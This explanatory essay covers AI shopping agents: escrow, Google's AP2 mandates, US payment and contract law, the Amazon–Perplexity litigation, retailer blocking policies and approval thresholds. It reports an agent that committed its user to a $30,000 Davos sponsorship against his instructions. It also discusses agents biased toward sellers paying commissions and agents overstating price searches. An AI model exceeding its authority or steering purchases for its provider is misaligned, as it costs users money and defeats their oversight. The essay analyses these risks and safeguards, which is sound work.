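A reservation shows that the seller has set the item aside, but the seller can still fail to send it. Escrow covers this by having a third party hold the payment until delivery. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes the sequence in a live marketplace where agents pay one another in digital currency, and *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes a similar one in which the seller must submit evidence. Together they give these steps:

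1. The buyer pays into an escrow account controlled by software.
2. The software links the deposit to a particular job.
3. The seller delivers and submits evidence.
4. An evaluator, which may be another agent, checks the evidence.
5. If the work passes, the software pays the seller, minus fees for the platform and the evaluator. If it fails or time runs out, the buyer gets a refund.

The evaluator matters because neither the buyer nor the seller can be trusted to decide whether the deal was completed. If the buyer decides and a missed deadline means a refund, a buyer can keep the tablet, say nothing and get its $27 back. If a missed deadline means payment, a seller can send nothing and wait. But *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, warns that a seller could bribe the evaluator or secretly run it.

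Evaluation also has to be cheap. If 15.4% of sales fail, as in the simulation, and the buyer loses the full price each time, the expected loss on a $27 tablet is about $4.16. A $5 evaluation fee would exceed that loss, but it would be well worth paying on a $500 phone.

A seller can prove that a parcel was delivered without having sent what the buyer paid for. *Fetch.ai* (2025) gives an example in which an escrow account pays a courier automatically once someone confirms delivery. That suits a courier, whose job is to move the parcel, but it doesn't verify the contents. *BazaarBench* cites an American eBay seller who mailed empty packages, which would have passed the same test. For goods, the software should hold the money until the buyer has had time to open the parcel.

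*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) suggests replacing the approval step with a mathematical proof. In its example, an agent arranges a trip, and the software releases the escrow once the agent proves that it has booked a room for every night and obtained the visa. If the deadline comes first, the buyer gets a refund. A small program can check the proof, so neither side has to trust the agent. However, both sides still have to trust the booking records that the proof relies on, which can show a valid booking for a room that the hotel has also sold to someone else.

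## Who authorises an agent's purchase and who bears the loss

Escrow protects a buyer whose seller doesn't deliver, but it doesn't help a principal whose agent agrees to something the principal never wanted. In January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small technology company in San Francisco, asked an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. It got him one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford, according to CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*

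According to the original New York Times account, reprinted in The Star's *AI agents* (2026), the agent messaged people connected with the event while Heyneman slept. After a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship, against Heyneman's instructions. When he told the organisers he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 just to attend.

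The agent made a promise in a conversation, and neither account mentions a payment, so a spending limit on Heyneman's card wouldn't have stopped it. Andrew Lee, whose company made the agent, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a user's request contains conflicting instructions. In the Times, he advised letting an agent draft any number of emails but making it check with its user before sending one.

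### From an instruction to a payment

The simplest way to let an agent pay is to give it a card number. The shop can check that the card is valid, but not whether the cardholder wanted this purchase. A spending limit caps the loss, but the agent can still buy anything that costs less than the limit. A prepaid balance doesn't cap spending if it refills automatically. Fortune (2026) describes an executive named Jenkins whose wallet for buying AI tokens charged his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out. Many of his staff needed approval to exceed their limits, but he had no such limit and noticed the spending only when he saw the total.

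Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, adds a mandate, a signed record of what the principal has authorised. *Agents of Commerce* describes an early version with separate mandates for the buyer's intent, the cart and the payment. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers how the agent pays and goes to the companies that handle the money. Each can be open, setting limits for a future purchase, or closed, approving one particular purchase.

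Suppose a user wants a blue rain jacket in a medium for at most $80, and wants her agent to buy it while she is at work:

1. The agent turns her request into open mandates that state the size, colour and price limit.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in a banking app, shows her these limits, and she signs them. The screen can't run on a language model. The mandates contain the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
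3. The agent finds a jacket for $78, and the shop sends a signed checkout with the item and price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates that contain a hash of the checkout, a short code that would change if anyone altered the item or the price.
5. The company that holds her card details checks the payment mandate against her limits and releases a payment credential.
6. The shop checks that the checkout is the one it signed and that it meets her limits. The shop's payment processor checks that the credential is for this purchase and takes the payment. Both return signed receipts.

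If the user is present, she approves the final checkout herself and doesn't need to sign limits in advance. Whether or not she is present, ordinary code has to do the checking, because the designers treat the agent as a potential attacker.

The order of the steps also helps the buyer keep her reservation price private. The shop signs its price before it receives the mandates, so it can't raise the price to $80 after learning that she would pay that much. The agent also has to withhold any limit that isn't needed for a particular check.

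### What a mandate proves

If the user later disputes the charge, the mandates and receipts show that she signed the limits, that her agent approved this jacket at $78, and that the shop accepted the order. They don't show that the jacket was a good choice. If it is worth $90 to her and another shop had the same one for $60, she has gained $12 instead of $30, even though every signature is valid. A mandate can rule out offers that fail the requirements, but the agent chooses among the rest using its selection rule.

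The record also depends on how the agent interpreted her request. If she asked for a waterproof jacket but the agent left "waterproof" out of the mandate and she signed it without noticing, a jacket that leaks will pass every check. The specification doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants.

A US bill of 21 July 2026 would address part of this problem. According to Fortune (2026), it would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop ways to verify that a user delegated authority. But it wouldn't expressly require a verifiable chain of evidence from the user's instructions, through the agent's actions, to the records of the retailer and the payment service. AP2 provides the later evidence in that chain, starting with the signed mandate.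 If a record of the conversation before the mandate exists, the agent's provider holds it.

Separate mandates can also add up to more than a user can afford. AP2 forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it receives a rejection of the previous one, so that it can't use one permission for several purchases. This rule works only if the agent obeys it, so the company that holds the card details would be wise to keep its own list of used mandates. Even then, two agents with an $80 mandate each can spend $160. Some visitors to the Kasbah trial in 1996 overspent in this way. The user needs software that keeps a running total of spending across all her agents.

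### How the other protocols fit together

AP2 is one of several protocols with similar names, most of which cover different steps. The payments company Eco sorts them like this:

| Step | Protocols or systems |
|---|---|
| Finding tools and services | Model Context Protocol |
| Messages between agents | Agent2Agent |
| Authorising the purchase | AP2, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol |
| Checkout | Agentic Commerce Protocol, Universal Commerce Protocol |
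| Moving the money | Card networks, bank transfers, digital currency |

OpenAI and Stripe launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol in 2025. At launch, the agent gave the shop a payment token that worked for only one seller and up to a set amount. Such a token limits where a faulty agent can spend and how much, but it doesn't record which product the buyer asked for. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google supports, handles the catalogue and the checkout. Google made AP2 compatible with it, so a shop can use UCP for the order and AP2 to check the buyer's permission.

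Visa's protocol helps a shop distinguish an agent from an unwanted bot. American Express also verifies agents' identities, and CBS News reports that American Express will protect eligible customers who use specified agents from charges caused by an agent's error. AP2 offers no such protection. Its mandates can serve as evidence in a dispute, but the specification doesn't determine who wins.

Agents so far account for only 0.4% of online shopping transactions worldwide, according to Bain & Company figures in Realtid's *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare*. The Daily Upside's *The Bots Are Ready to Shop But Are the Humans?* reports that OpenAI has moved away from letting shoppers check out directly in ChatGPT and now has retailers set up their own apps there.

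### When an agent's contract binds its principal

In the United States, the main text is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. A principal therefore can't avoid a purchase contract merely by showing that nobody reviewed it.

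Section 14 doesn't address what happens when an agent ignores its instructions. For human agents, courts ask whether the other side reasonably relied on signs from the principal that the agent had authority. How far this test applies to software is unsettled. A shop that checked a signed mandate would have a strong argument that the purchase was authorised, while someone who had only exchanged messages with a bot, as in the Davos case, would have a weaker one. Some retailers try to settle the matter in advance. Best Buy's terms treat a purchase through a digital agent as the customer's own, according to Realtid.

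Section 10 of the act lets an individual cancel the effect of a mistake made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, such as ordering 100 jackets instead of one, if that agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual has to report the mistake promptly, take reasonable steps to return anything received, and not have benefited from it.

This rule is poorly suited to mistakes made by the buyer's own agent. It covers an error "made by the individual", and a court might not count an agent's misreading of a request as the individual's error. Most online shops also show a confirmation page before payment. A shop could argue that this page gave the buyer a chance to correct the order, even if only her agent saw it.

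Another part of section 10 may matter more for mandates. It covers changes and errors that occur while a record passes between the parties. If both sides agreed to use a security procedure but only one followed it, that side can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. A shop that agreed to check mandates but did not could therefore lose a sale.

### Refunds and chargebacks

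US federal law limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. The rules for debit cards and bank transfers generally don't treat a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave the card or login to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop that person's transfers. Lawmakers wrote these rules with people in mind, so it isn't clear how they apply to software.

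JPMorgan Chase's chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, warned in October 2026 that customers who hand over their login details could be responsible if an agent takes an unwanted action, according to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*. A payment credential restricted to one purchase is also safer in this respect, because the agent never needs the login.

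Credit-card customers can also dispute a charge when the seller didn't deliver the goods as agreed. In the EU and the UK, consumers can cancel most online purchases from businesses within 14 days without giving a reason, although they may have to pay for the return. Exceptions include hotel rooms for particular dates and goods made to order. This right would probably let the user return her jacket, but it wouldn't cover a sponsorship bought for a company.

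For the $80 jacket, the likely results are:

| What went wrong | Whether the mandates reveal it | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent paid $95 | Yes | The company that approved the payment despite the limit |
| The jacket never arrived | No, this needs delivery records | The seller, after a chargeback |
| The agent left out "waterproof" | No, the signed limits look complete | The buyer, unless she can return it or has cover for agent errors |
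| Another shop charged $60 | No | The buyer, unless she can return it |

The buyer might also try to recover her loss from the company that provides the agent. Whether she succeeded would depend on the company's terms and on whether it had promised or done anything for which a court would hold it liable.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

A user's permission doesn't oblige a shop to deal with her agent. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser whose assistant can log into a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store. They mainly disagreed over Perplexity's decision not to send websites a label showing that an agent was active. The label would have let Amazon block the agent.

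On 9 March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant, Comet, from Amazon's store. The judge relied on a part of computer-hacking law that, according to Jones Day (2026), no court had previously applied to AI agents. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith (2026) explained in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* that Comet runs on the user's computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The court therefore held that it was the user who "accessed" Amazon's computers, with Comet as a tool.

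The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity. They found only weak evidence for Amazon's claim that it would lose goodwill because the assistant might not pick the best price or product. But they limited the ruling to the facts before them and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for what its assistant does. They also noted that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service.

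Amazon then turned to those terms. The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon filed an amended complaint eleven days later, in which it relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted.

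Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had trimmed the suit but let claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The case is therefore unresolved, and the August ruling gives agents no general right to shop where they like.

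### How blocking affects prices

Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, on 20 September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Constantin reports that customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent had violated conditions the customers had agreed to. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods.

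Other retailers have chosen different limits:

| Retailer | Policy towards outside agents in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocks browsing and buying |
| eBay | Permits some search and navigation, but bans orders without human review |
| Target | Allows browsing in some cases and blocks it in others |
| Tapestry | Sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents out of its own checkout |
| Walmart | Lets shoppers pick items in Google's Gemini, then has its own agent handle the basket |
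| QVC | Lets agents complete purchases |
| Shopify | Has opened a catalogue of 1 billion listings to agents |

The Paypers' *eBay limits third-party AI agent access* (2026) and PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) report these policies. Retailers also block agents unintentionally. Engadget reports that Walmart's checks that visitors are human stopped Muse, even though Walmart is one of Meta's retail partners.

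Retailers have some practical reasons for caution. According to The Paypers, Muse could keep items on The RealReal, a second-hand designer shop, away from other buyers by repeatedly adding them to a user's cart. But blocking an agent can also create risks. When Muse lost access to eBay, it sometimes sent users to outside sites that mirrored eBay's listings.

A blocked agent has fewer prices to compare. In the earlier meal example, with prices spread evenly between $8 and $14, the lowest of n prices averages

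8 + 6 ÷ (n + 1)

With three sellers, the average lowest price is $9.50. If one of them blocks the agent, it rises to $10. With 13 sellers, losing one adds only 3 cents. Which seller is missing matters more. If the blocked seller charges between $7 and $13 and tends to be a dollar cheaper than the other two, losing it raises the average lowest price from about $9.08 to $10.

The seller missing from an agent's search is often very large. PYMNTS reports that 59.7% of US consumers' most recent AI-assisted purchases were still completed on Amazon's own site. An agent that can't search Amazon may report the lowest price it found as the lowest available, so it should tell its user which shops it couldn't check.

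### Commissions and advertising

Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep other companies' agents out. The Daily Upside puts Amazon's expected advertising sales for 2026 at nearly $84 billion, much of it from merchants that pay for better positions in search results. An agent that doesn't browse those results threatens that income. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Perplexity made this argument when Amazon sued, saying that agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising". This gives Amazon a motive to overstate its security concerns, though they may still be valid. Amazon has its own agent, Buy for Me, which can purchase from other brands' websites.

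An agent's provider can have a similar conflict with its user. In the earlier example, Seller C's $13 product leaves the buyer $1 better off than Seller B's $11 one. If both sellers pay the provider a 5% commission, it earns 55 cents from B and 65 cents from C, so its interest happens to match the buyer's. If B raises its commission to 10%, the provider earns $1.10 from B, and so earns more when the agent recommends the product that is worse for the buyer. Both purchases are within a mandate with a $15 limit, so the conflict isn't visible in the payment record.

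Charging every seller the same fee would remove the provider's reason to prefer B, but the provider would still earn more when the user buys something than when she buys nothing. It would also have a reason to leave out sellers that pay no fee. A subscription paid by the user avoids both problems if the provider doesn't also take money from sellers. Advertising inside an agent raises the same concern, and The Daily Upside notes that Amazon could put advertised products into its Alexa for Shopping assistant.

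Outsiders could test for this bias with a choice experiment that varies only which seller pays the commission, though they would normally need the provider's cooperation to set the commissions. If the agent's choices follow the commission, it is serving its provider at the user's expense.

### Approving every purchase or only some

A user can guard against bad choices and conflicts of interest by approving each purchase, but this takes time. Let a be the cost of a review, e the chance that the agent has chosen wrongly, d the chance that the user notices, and L the loss from a wrong purchase. A review is worthwhile if

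e × d × L > a, or L > a ÷ (e × d)

Suppose a user values the minute it takes to review a purchase at 50 cents and catches 80% of the agent's mistakes. If the agent errs 2% of the time, she should review purchases where a mistake would cost her more than about $31. If it errs 21% of the time, the threshold falls to about $3.

The higher error rate may be realistic. According to Realtid, Visa gave shopping tasks to 22 models from 12 developers, and the models failed about 43% of the time. In more than half of the failures, the agent bought a product that didn't meet the user's requirements, so more than a fifth of all attempts ended in a wrong purchase. Visa sells payment services for agents, and the tasks may have been harder than ordinary shopping, so the figure is only a rough guide.

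The next table shows the expected monthly cost for a user whose agent makes 36 purchases of $20 and four of $200. The cost includes the time spent on reviews and the price of any wrong purchases that get through, assuming no refunds.

| Policy | Agent errs 2% of the time | Agent errs 21% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | $30.40 | $319.20 |
| Approval for every purchase | $26.08 | $83.84 |
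| Approval only for the $200 purchases | $19.60 | $186.80 |

A limit with exceptions costs least when the agent is reliable. If the agent is unreliable, the user should check every purchase, and might do better to shop for herself. Checking every purchase works only if she keeps paying attention. If forty requests a month make her careless and she catches only 40% of mistakes, the cost of this approach with the reliable agent rises from $26.08 to $38.24, which is more than with no approval at all.

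The threshold should depend on what the user could lose, which may be much less than the price. If she can return a $200 jacket for $8, she may not need to review the purchase, but she should check a $60 ticket that she can't return. She should also check messages that could commit her to a later payment. The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?* describes how Muse asked a columnist for permission before calling the columnist's internet provider to negotiate a lower bill. In the Davos case, a similar request before the agent agreed to the sponsorship would have taken Heyneman a minute to answer in the morning.
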